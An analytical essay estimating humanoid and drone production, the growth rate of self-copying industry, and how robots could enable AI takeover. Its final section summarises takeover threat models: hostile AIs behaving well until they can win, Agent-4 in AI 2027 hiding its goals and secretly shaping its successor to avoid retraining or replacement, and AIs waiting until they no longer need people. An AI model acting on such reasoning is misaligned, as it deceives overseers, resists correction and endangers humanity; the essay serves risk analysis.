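The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of rapid growth. Drone production could increase sooner, since small workshops can make drones before anyone builds a large plant. An AI that wanted to threaten people could therefore get new drones much earlier than an AI that needed humanoids to do people's work could get those.

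These are yearly rates at the end of the period, so they don't show how many robots would exist. If humanoid production rose steadily from 200,000 a year to 1.5 million, factories would make about 2 million in those three years. If it rose to 10 million, they would make about 7.5 million, or one for every 270 manual workers. The true totals would probably be lower, because most of the growth would come late.

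The most doubtful part of the scenario is the sudden surge in demand, which requires robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027. Robots that still fail at nearly half of ordinary household chores will not create that demand. If useful robots arrive in 2030 instead, suppliers will have had longer to prepare, but the wait for new factories will be about as long.

### What companies have promised and delivered

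Tesla has the most ambitious targets and a poor record of meeting them. It designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year and hopes eventually to make 10 million a year in Texas. A million humanoids built from Denain and Rivière's parts list would need 6 million planetary reducers, twice what the world makes. Optimus uses custom gears, so its needs will differ. Musk once predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 Tesla had still not reported any robots from its new line, according to Interesting Engineering.

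Lambert, citing The Information, reports that Tesla's production rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and that managers want more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even at 300 a week, Tesla would make about 15,600 a year, almost as many humanoids as the whole world made in 2025. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. Their hands are fragile, and some of Tesla's suppliers can't maintain quality at higher volumes.

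Tesla has published no production figure for Optimus. Its third-quarter report left the space for the robot's production capacity blank, as 易 (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits how fast Tesla can build it. Musk told shareholders on 3 December to expect a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He had said in October that the robots might still wear out after a month of use.

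Figure said its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and that it aimed to build 100,000 over four years. It later announced it had raised output 24-fold and demonstrated one robot an hour. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that the company had built about 350 of its Figure 03 model by April 2026 and 1,000 by early November. At one an hour around the clock, the 650 robots built between those dates would have taken 27 days instead of more than six months. The line can evidently reach that rate for a while, but Figure is running it at roughly a tenth of its stated capacity. The company has done better on cost, and says a Figure 03 costs 90% less than the previous model.

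1X, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, has similar plans. It says in *NEO Factory* that it can make up to 10,000 robots a year in California and expects to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. It planned its first customer deliveries for 2026. In July, Interesting Engineering found more than 10,000 advance orders but no independent confirmation of how many robots had reached customers. Growing from 10,000 to 100,000 robots a year in about a year and a half would match the growth of American synthetic rubber production during World War II.

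Chinese makers deliver far more robots. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while Figure and Agility shipped about 150 each. Some Chinese targets are also ambitious. UBTECH's target for 2026 is 5,000 Walker S robots, but it delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨. It would have to ship roughly 4,000 more in the second half to meet its target.

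Chinese makers can build humanoids by the thousand, but few of their customers use them for work. Unitree's share prospectus shows that 70 to 74% of the humanoids it sold in 2025 went to universities and research institutions, and only about 9% to industry, according to Interesting Engineering. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working, Nexithon Technologies reports. Humanoids' lack of useful skills is limiting sales more than a lack of gears or factories, and they would need more of those skills before the scenario for 2030 could begin.

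## Production that copies itself

Factories run by people can grow only as fast as people can build, equip and staff them. If machines could do all of that work, from mining the ore to assembling the robots, growth would be limited by how quickly the whole system could copy itself. Forethought and Damon Binder have each estimated this rate, and both get roughly one doubling a year with today's technology. Both also assume that AI and robots can already replace every worker involved, which is a very big assumption given what robots can do now.

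### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on whether a machine could copy itself. People commonly argued that it couldn't, because it would need a description of itself to build a duplicate. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice, as Freitas and Gilbreath explain in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. Following the tape, the machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the duplicate on. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because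 the machine can copy it without interpreting it.

This was only an informal sketch, so von Neumann also worked out a mathematical version. It uses an endless checkerboard where each square is in one of 29 states, and each square's next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this board could build a copy of itself, which showed that a self-copying machine is logically possible.

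Von Neumann pointed out that self-reproduction from a sea of parts becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. For example, a robot that can insert a fuse can "reproduce" if somebody supplies robots that are complete except for a fuse. A real factory has to make its parts or buy them.

### Closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. It would mine the soil, make its own parts and grow into a larger factory that could build duplicates of itself. The group chose 100 tons, about the mass of four Apollo landers, partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

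The study's central problem was closure, the share of its own parts, materials and work that a production system can supply. Suppose the lunar factory can make everything except ball bearings. The designers could add a machine that makes bearings, but some of that machine's parts may need a special steel that the factory can't make. So the group proposed working in rounds, finding the gaps, filling them and checking the enlarged system again. In a separate NASA memorandum that year, *Self-replicating systems*, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro outlined a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate such a system, but NASA never built one.

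The RepRap printer is a much more modest example that does exist. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005 to make a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts, and in 2008 one printer made these parts for another. Early models could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Their closure was considerably lower by cost, because the other half included the motors, the electronics and the heated nozzle, which are much harder to make than plastic brackets. It was close to zero for assembly, because a person had to put the printer together.

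A self-copying system needs energy and information as well as materials. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-total closure in all three the most critical issue for self-replication. One option for the lunar factory was to have workers on Earth control it remotely, so that it would copy its machinery but get much of its information from outside. A software-only AI could supply the information but would need someone else's machines for everything else.

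### The last five percent

Even if a system can make 95% of itself, the supply of the remaining 5% can limit how fast it grows. Suppose a group of automated factories has to buy 5% of the value of each new plant from outside, perhaps as advanced chips, and suppliers can deliver only $50 million worth a year. The group can then add at most $1 billion of new plant a year, however large it becomes, because $50 million is 5% of $1 billion.

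Its growth is then linear instead of exponential. If the factories are worth $1 billion at the start, they can double in the first year, but the next three doublings take two, four and eight years. Cutting the outside share to 1% would raise the limit to $5 billion a year, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise it to $50 billion, but growth would still be linear unless the outside supply grew too.

An AI could get around this by trading with a growing human economy, which would let it buy more each year. It could also stockpile chips. With $1 billion of chips in storage, the same factories could add $20 billion of plant, which is more than four doublings. Chips are small and light for their value, so they would be among the easier things to stockpile, but replacing worn-out chips would use up part of the stock.

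### A network of factories

No single robot is likely to copy itself, so the whole network that produces robots has to copy itself instead. The NASA study group discussed an old argument that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can build an assembly line. This is true, but toolmakers, steel mills, mines and power stations can together produce an assembly line, and some of the trucks made on assembly lines carry parts between them.

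Forethought expects robot production to involve many kinds of machine in many factories, making "parts for machines which produce parts for machines", and expects only the whole set to be able to copy itself. FANUC's robots, for example, already help to build more robots, but the steel, chips and electricity come from other companies.

A network of factories is easier to build than a universal machine because each factory needs to do only one job, but it is also easier to break. If only one plant makes a certain bearing and that plant burns down, the network stops growing once it has used up its stock of those bearings.

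### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought's first estimate compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new factory equipment, it can produce the equivalent of itself in a year.

Forethought's note gives the value produced by American manufacturing in 2022 as $2.6bn and the physical capital used as $5.4bn, but both figures must be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official statistics, lists American manufacturers' fixed assets that year at $5,464 billion. Opportimes, citing the Commerce Department, gives their value added as $2,650 billion. The error doesn't change the result because the ratio is the same either way.

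Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. This assumes that none of the new equipment works until the whole copy is finished. If each new machine instead helps make more as soon as it is finished, capital grows at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 48% a year, and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.4 years.

Neither figure allows for equipment wearing out. If a tenth of it wore out each year, 1.4 years would become about 1.8. Both figures also leave out the cost of replacing workers. The value a factory adds includes wages, and the calculation treats all of it as available for new equipment, which is roughly right only if robots and chips are very cheap. The $5.4 trillion also includes plants that make food, medicines and petrol, which couldn't easily switch to making machine tools.

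Data on American factories suggest a doubling time of about two years. Forethought shortens this to "roughly 1 year or less" by guessing that superhuman AI would make the equipment more productive, which might cut it by a factor of two to four.

The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. If it cost what robots cost now and worked as well as the best human workers, Forethought's basic calculation gives about five months. Because the robots would have to build factories as well as more robots, Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then suggests that AI could halve this by doing the office and engineering work that now accounts for part of a robot's price, which again gives about a year or less.

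Forethought is right to put less weight on this second method. The money a robot earns can buy another robot only if a factory has one to sell. The note is also inconsistent about how long the first doublings would take. The main text says "on the order of a year", while an appendix ends with "a few years".

### Binder's model

Binder's calculation is more careful because it follows what each industry needs from the others. It rests on a model of growth that von Neumann published in English in 1945, and in its simplest form it is one equation:

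**x = Ax + gKx**

Here *x* lists how much each industry produces in a year. *A* is a table of the materials and parts each industry uses up per unit of output, and *K* is a table of the equipment it has to own per unit of yearly output. *Ax* is therefore everything the industries use up, and *gKx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. If nobody consumes anything, these two add up to total output.

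An economy with only two industries, one making machines and one making material, shows how this works. Suppose that:

- each new machine uses up 0.4 units of material;
- making one machine a year takes one machine;
- making one unit of material a year takes two machines.

If this economy makes 100 machines a year, it uses 40 units of material. It needs 100 machines to make the new machines and 80 to make the material. These 180 machines produce 100 new ones a year, so *g* is 100/180, which is 1/1.8 or about 56% a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.556, or about 1.25 years.

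The economy grows this fast only if it has the right mix of industries. If it made 80 units of material a year, half would pile up unused, and the machines that made that half would be wasted. Von Neumann worked out how to find the best mix and the maximum growth rate for any number of industries.

Binder also accounts for wear. If a tenth of the machines in the example wore out each year, 18 of the 100 new ones would be replacements, and the doubling time would rise to about 1.5 years. Delays also slow growth, because machines produce nothing until they start work. A delay multiplies the number of machines needed for the same output by *e* raised to the power of *g* times the delay. If each machine took half a year to start work and none wore out, the doubling time would rise from 1.25 years to about 1.56.

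### The result for 402 industries

Binder filled in the tables from the same US data on 402 industries that he used to count the work, though only 398 of them fit the format his model needs. He replaced human workers with robots at $30,000 each and servers to run them. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the doubling time changes as he adds more realistic costs. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

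| What the model includes | Doubling time with today's operating hours | Doubling time if plants run day and night, with maintenance stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel that need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in building and installing | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| A share of output for people to consume | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

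In this fast-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Construction and machinery together make up more than a third. A robot that did $30-an-hour work 24 hours a day would earn $30,000 in about six weeks, but the economy can't double that quickly, because most of what it has to copy is buildings, machine tools and power stations.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder ran a coarser version of the model, with free labour, for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures look unreliable, the doubling time averaged 1.3 years and ranged from 1.0 in France to 1.8 in Germany. He couldn't find reliable data for China.

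The growth rate depends more on the price of robots and computing than Binder's August essay suggests. Binder says that even a tenfold increase in their cost "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but in his tables it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours. Such an increase is quite possible, because the computing cost is based on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, and the plausible range for that spans a factor of 10,000.

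Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if AI didn't also automate research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, counts growth of more than 30% a year as explosive, a lower bar than Binder's result. It still advises against high confidence in such growth, partly because the predictions extend economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

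The same caution applies to Binder, whose tables describe how industries behave when they employ people and grow by a few percent a year. The equation can easily represent an economy that doubles every year, but no industrial economy has come close to growing that fast.

### A slow start

A yearly doubling is the growth rate of an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which today's economy does not. Machinery, for example, is about 1% of American output but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's mix to that one, using a simpler set of 71 industries. In the model, a planner invests for the fastest growth while keeping people's consumption at its present level.

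In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both start from a low level. Electricity output is the slowest to double among the important industries, and Binder uses it as the best single measure of the economy's size. Its first doubling takes 2.4 years if plants run day and night, or 4.3 years at today's hours. After allowing for construction delays and realistic saving, he estimates four to five years. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first.

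The number of robots would grow from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder checks this against Epoch AI's work on human-run factories, from which he takes a plausible range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030. He thinks the two paths would start out broadly similar.

Converting existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months. Most are already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for making steel.

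An automated sector could also start small. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagines investors putting a fixed share of national output into it each year while it reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, about what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%. The difference is only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment. This would suit an AI with limited resources, but only if its machines could already do every job in the chain.

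All of these times start from the day when AI can do all the work, so they can't be added to today's date. The model also assumes that investors move immediately. But companies would probably have automated much of their work by then, which would shorten the transition.

### Work and parts that run short

If people still had to do one task in 20, the 20-fold growth Binder calculates would be just over four doublings. After that, growth would slow to the pace at which people could do the remaining tasks.

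The economists Jones and Tonetti model this kind of limit. In their model every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if machines do some tasks infinitely well. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". This is compatible with Binder's arithmetic, since output can grow a lot before a weak link stops the growth. Binder expects AI to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by the time they would limit growth.

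The 20-fold figure also assumes that people who lose other jobs can do the remaining one. Most of them can probably clear a blocked drain, but very few can adjust a machine in a chip plant, and training them might take years.

Parts can run short in the same way, even if all the work is automated. A commenter on the original post of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought production of the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that raising the industry's production could make up for its long lead times. But he conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail, and that the problem might not be visible in his model because chips are grouped into a larger sector.

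This is a general weakness of the method, which measures most things in dollars and averages them over a whole industry. A machine that only one company in the world can make therefore looks like any other machine of the same price. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so American industry would have to be able to make whatever the country now imports. Finding the true bottlenecks would require a list of actual parts, much like the one NASA's lunar factory would have needed.

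### Ore, oil and electricity

Growth on this scale would use a great deal of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would mean mining roughly that much again. Ore has also gone from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now, and each halving of the grade means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper.

Even so, Binder finds that scarcer metals would barely slow growth over the first few doublings, because mining is only about 1% of output. In an economy ten times the present size, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton. Beyond that there may be a barrier, because below about 0.1% copper, the metal is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. By then, manufacturers would probably have switched most wiring to aluminium, which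 is bulkier but extremely common.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of what is left. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also modelled an all-electric economy, using the prices he expects in 2030. The doubling time was about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries, compared with 0.9 years with fossil fuels.

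The solar figure is too optimistic. It assumes four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter that this isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply. A reader of Forethought's note also pointed out that a solar panel takes time to generate the energy used to make it. If that takes a year, the number of panels can't double in less than about eight months, even if all their energy goes into making more.

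Forethought doubts that resources will stop growth, because people have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. Another reader replied that for most of history, the supply of good land did limit human numbers. Both are right about their periods, but output didn't double every year in either one, so we can't tell from them how quickly an economy could find substitutes when it needed them every few months.

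### Whether anyone would stop it

Binder thinks regulation would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because someone would eventually allow the robots. If one American state banned them, investors would build in a neighbouring one, and if the United States gave them up, China could soon have a much larger industrial base. A country that refused them would also see its neighbours grow rich.

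Slow permits alone wouldn't be enough to prevent rapid growth. In Binder's model, a two-year delay before buildings become useful, typical of a four-year construction project, lengthens the doubling time only from 0.9 years to 1.4.

An outright ban by a few governments might work better than he suggests. He says that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", but his own model depends on the whole supply chain. A country that permitted such an economy would still need chips, precision gears and rare-earth magnets, whose supply a handful of countries control. If they refused to sell, it would have to develop its own, and the missing parts would limit its growth until it could make them.

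People might also not want so much growth. One commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that an arms race has no natural limit, and Binder makes a similar argument about competition. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. That gives governments a reason to keep building even after their citizens have everything they want.

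### The cost of speed

When output doubles every ten months, steel that sits in a half-finished factory for two years could have gone into equipment that multiplied more than fivefold in that time. Such an economy would therefore favour whatever it could put to use soonest.

A fast-growing economy would also have little reason to build things to last. After ten yearly doublings, everything that exists today would be about a thousandth of the total, so a bridge that lasts a century would be worth hardly more than one that lasts ten years. In the interview with Moorhouse, Binder discussed why such an economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. This might make an AI's task easier, because robots are worse at repairs than at almost any other work, and replacing a cheap machine takes less skill than repairing it.

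Running machines day and night also wears them out faster. Binder's main figures assume that equipment wears out with age, regardless of how much it is used. If wear rises in step with use, annual growth falls only slightly, by about 2.5 percentage points from around 80% for plants that run day and night with maintenance stops, and by about nine points from around 130% for plants that never stop.

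Some assumptions make the estimates too low. Binder's basic model keeps 2017 methods, including much of what companies buy for their staff. If a mining company buys lunch for its miners, the model counts the lunches as an input to ore. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes costs like these, along with offices, drivers' cabs and personnel departments, and finds that growth would be faster.

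### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler expects chains of specialised machines to do most of the work of building robots, rather than the humanoids people usually picture. In *Toward deep automation*, he calls humanoids "needlessly costly, clumsy, and slow" for factory work. One robot hand on the market in 2022 cost €110,000, which he reckons was about half the value of its weight in gold.

Drexler thinks the main bottleneck is designing those machines and making their parts. He expects AI to design machines that existing computer-controlled cutting tools and 3D printers can make, and then to use the new machines to make others. An AI that was good at engineering but bad at controlling robot hands could contribute a lot this way. Current models are much better at writing programs than at fitting parts together, so they may be able to help with design sooner than with assembly.

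This is an objection to humanoids, not to rapid growth. Forethought also expects specialised machines to replace humanoids, and Binder uses humanoids only because their cost is easy to estimate. If Drexler is right about how much cheaper the alternatives are, both may have underestimated how fast growth could be.

But specialised machines make closure harder. A thousand different devices need a thousand designs and far more kinds of spare part than a thousand identical robots do. A large economy can support this variety because it makes each part in huge numbers. A small group of factories operating without outside supplies would probably do better with fewer kinds of machine, even if they were slow.

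### Flies, rats and later doublings

The most extreme predictions are about what happens after the first few doublings, and they are speculative. Forethought suggests that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, and compares this with how fast animals reproduce. A fruit fly takes about a week to become an adult and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so under ideal conditions a population can double in roughly a day. A rat population takes about six weeks to double.

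The comparison assumes that machines could one day match what evolution has achieved, which is plausible in the long run, and that such machines could still build an industrial economy, which is much less certain. A fly lives in something close to von Neumann's sea of parts. It eats fruit and yeast, which already contain the complex molecules it needs, and it doesn't have to make steel or a computer chip. One reader suggested duckweed instead, a plant that doubles within days on sunlight and simple nutrients. This answers most of the objection about food, but not the objection that the organism doesn't make industrial products such as steel.

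Forethought also argues that robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it guesses that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the figure is three and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take a year and a half in total, the three after that nine months, and so on.

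Forethought extends this trend to the number of robots the Earth could power. With 5% of the sunlight that reaches it, the planet could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the number of robots, the last ones would take a few hours. With the most aggressive figure for how fast the growth rate rises, they would take less than a second, which is impossible for anything that has to be assembled.

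The trend can't continue indefinitely, because with three doublings per step, an infinite number of doublings would take six years. Forethought suggests that a likely limit is some other kind of equipment whose cost falls more slowly. For example, if robots became twice as easy to make every few months but power stations did not, the supply of power stations would limit how fast production could grow.

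## Takeover scenarios that use robots, and what could stop them

Writers on AI takeover describe three main ways robots could help an AI gain power. The AI could suddenly seize machines that people already use. People could hand over automated industry to it willingly, over a period of years. Or the AI could build new machines in secret.

| Scenario | What the AI needs | How visible it is | How long it takes |
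|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Large numbers of capable robots already in use, and a way to command many at once | Hardly visible beforehand, obvious once it starts | Perhaps hours or days |
| Handover | Owners who profit from automation and trust the AI | In plain sight, but looks like ordinary business | Months to a few years on the fastest forecasts, decades on the slowest |
| Hidden construction | Money, human helpers, a site, and supplies of parts and power | Has to stay unnoticed while it grows | Probably years |

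The scenarios can also be combined. For example, a long handover would put in place the robots that an AI might later turn against their owners.

### Seizing machines that already exist

Vermeer and colleagues worry mainly about an attacker seizing control of robots. They think the most dangerous robots would combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable AI, and that a large population of these might be "one software update or hack away" from a robot insurgency. The attacker could be a hostile state or an AI acting for itself. Either would face relatively few defenders, since the world's robots already far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff.

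Very few of today's robots have that combination, and there is only about one humanoid for every 20,000 manual workers. An AI that seized all of them tomorrow could do a lot of damage, but it couldn't keep its own power stations running, so the people fighting it could wait for the batteries to run down.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots will be available for it to take over. If humanoid production reaches the 10 million a year that Epoch AI's researchers consider plausible for 2030, there could be one humanoid for every 270 manual workers by then. The danger of AI seizing robots therefore depends on whether very capable AI arrives before or after large numbers of useful robots.

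### Handing over industry willingly

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Its developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is more than 5% of the world's working-age population.

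The number of copies is very uncertain because estimates of how much computation would match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. The same calculation could give a few million copies or tens of billions. But even a few million skilled workers who never sleep and can copy themselves would be formidable.

These workers would have far too few robots. With 300 million copies and 100,000 humanoids, there would be 3,000 copies for each robot. Karnofsky expects people to fix this shortage themselves. Because using AI is profitable, they would build it into the whole economy and might let it operate large numbers of robots, vehicles and military drones. If the AI systems were hostile, they would mostly behave well while their numbers and power grew, then act together once they thought they could win. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which rebels avoid doomed attacks and wait until they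 have a real chance of winning.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a similarly patient misaligned AI, Agent-4. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because people would eventually notice. As long as it seems trustworthy, its developers keep giving it more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity and the design of its own successor.

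Companies and governments have already begun handing physical work to AI-controlled robots, with no hostile AI involved. In June 2026 the Chinese government launched a national drive to move humanoid robots from laboratories into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops, according to Cheung (2026), in *The Deployment Gap*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a team of UBTECH humanoids that lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality at a Zeekr car factory in March 2025, coordinated by a single reasoning model. Today's humanoids do little useful work, but owners and governments want them to do more.

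In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, described how a handover might speed up. He said that a company with a superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make humanoids, mining and construction robots, self-driving vehicles, and the machine tools to equip more factories.

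Kokotajlo imagines people doing most of the work at first. The company would pay millions of them to work in special economic zones, where the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. Robots would gradually replace them. He thinks a superintelligence would learn to control robots very quickly, and that making enough robots would be the harder problem.

The evidence on robot production supports Kokotajlo's view that it would be the harder problem, but not the fastest version of his timetable. Car plants take months to convert and don't make the precision gears that humanoids need, and Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 allows three years of growth after a sudden jump in demand. That forecast assumes human managers, and nobody knows how much faster a superintelligence could go. Kokotajlo's main evidence is that the computing power AI companies use for training has been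 growing about threefold a year in peacetime. He infers that a wartime effort directed by a superintelligence should go faster.

Forethought argues that faster industrial growth would, other things equal, let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on an AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Forethought expects AI to automate desk work before physical work, partly because there is much more data on desk work. Factories also take far longer to build than programs take to copy. There would therefore be a period when AI was extremely capable but still needed people. People could use that period to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, but rapid industrial growth would shorten it.

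Rivalry could shorten the period further. Forethought thinks a country that led in AI and robotics might quickly gain a decisive military advantage, which would give its rivals a strong reason not to slow down.

The two sides disagree least about the handover scenario. Timothy B. Lee, who expects any takeover to be gradual, told a reader in the comments on Understanding AI that it was "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He concluded that people should avoid putting AI in charge of weapons and other key infrastructure.

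### Building in secret

Karnofsky thinks hostile AI systems would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots or weapons. Without one, people who discovered the plan could shut down the few places where most of the servers are. Human allies would own or rent the site, so it would look like an ordinary business. It would keep growing until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

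Lee finds this hard to believe. In the comments on Understanding AI, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would still need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need ports and airports before construction could start, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small workshops could make small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment.

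This is a strong argument against a secret robot army, because making millions of humanoids would take many huge plants and a large share of the world's precision gears. But the headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario doesn't have to produce robots on that scale. It would mainly house computers, and he lists hacking and advanced weapons as other ways to win.

Lee's argument is also weaker if a government sides with the AI, since that government could provide the land, workers and permits. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with one of America's adversaries. The scenario compares such an alliance to that of Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital and later destroyed it with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies.

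It seems that a patient AI could control more machinery, at less risk, by waiting for people to hand over theirs than by building its own in secret. The owners would pay for the factories and defend them, and the AI would have to hide only its intentions.

### Whether robots have to come first

Many of these writers think an AI could begin without robots, because people would do the physical work. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPT-4o, a chatbot model with many devoted users. When OpenAI switched it off, many of them demanded it back, even though it hadn't been trying to win supporters. The two writers think a smart AI that was trying could do much better.

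Lee doubts that this kind of influence would be enough. In Understanding AI, he argues that an AI would need co-conspirators to work for months or years and keep the secret from friends and family. People tend to trust old friends and those they meet in person, and an AI is neither. One reader replied that an AI wouldn't need loyal conspirators if it controlled systems that millions of people already take instructions from, such as the software that tells warehouse staff what to pack.

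Both points seem right, but they apply to different scenarios. Secret construction would require loyalty from people who knew what they were helping to build, while workers in a handover would only be doing their ordinary jobs. The staff at Luna's shop in San Francisco already take instructions from an AI manager without having been tricked into it.

Other writers expect biological or molecular technology to make robots unnecessary, so an AI would not have to wait for anyone to build ten million humanoids. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises a story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an AI named Sable. Sable gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. After making itself much smarter, it invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

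There is little evidence that such microscopic factories are close. Lee cites a major scientific review from 2006, which found that the feasibility of building objects atom by atom "cannot be reliably predicted". As of 2023, he knew of no meaningful progress since. Chips are the best example of manufacturing at that scale, and a single chip plant costs billions of dollars. Kraus thinks even a superintelligence might find the microscopic factories hard to invent, especially if it was only moderately smarter than people.

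In her interview with Lee, Ajeya Cotra suggests that AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produces small, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She treats this as a separate route to AI that can survive without people, and doesn't think anyone can show that its probability is very low. Forethought expects nanotechnology to come after robot factories, but allows that AI might develop it sooner.

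A lack of robots would mainly limit an AI that wanted to outlive humanity and had no quick route to molecular technology. An AI that only wanted to hold power could have people do its physical work for a long time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly think that misaligned AI in general is a worry even without robots, but that robots would make it considerably worse.

### Could an AI just wait?

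An AI that depends on people has a good reason not to attack early. AI Impacts argues that killing everyone today would be suicide for the AI, and that an AI with long-term goals would want to survive to pursue them.

The argument that an AI wouldn't attack the people it depends on assumes that the AI has long-term goals and judges its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not care about its survival, though it would also have less reason to seek power. It also points out that some people commit murder-suicide. Dependence wouldn't deter an AI that was reckless or wrongly believed it could run the power grid, although the attack would probably still doom it.

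The main reply is that an AI could wait until it no longer needed people. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that such an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans once humans had lost control. AI Impacts thinks an AI that took power early would struggle to keep its supply chain going, because it would need cooperation from all the people with the right skills, who are spread across the world. This would be a serious problem for an AI that had openly seized power, but much less of one for an AI that people still trusted, because the workers it needed would already be doing their jobs.

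Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developers might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer model that wanted something else. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 responds to this risk by secretly designing its successor to share its goals, and another AI helps to catch it. *AI 2027* gives the difficulty of controlling a successor as one reason a real AI might try to escape instead. An AI that expected to lose its chance might act before it was ready. A failed attempt could do a great deal of harm, but it would also warn people while they still controlled the machines.

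### Gradual change and untestable stories

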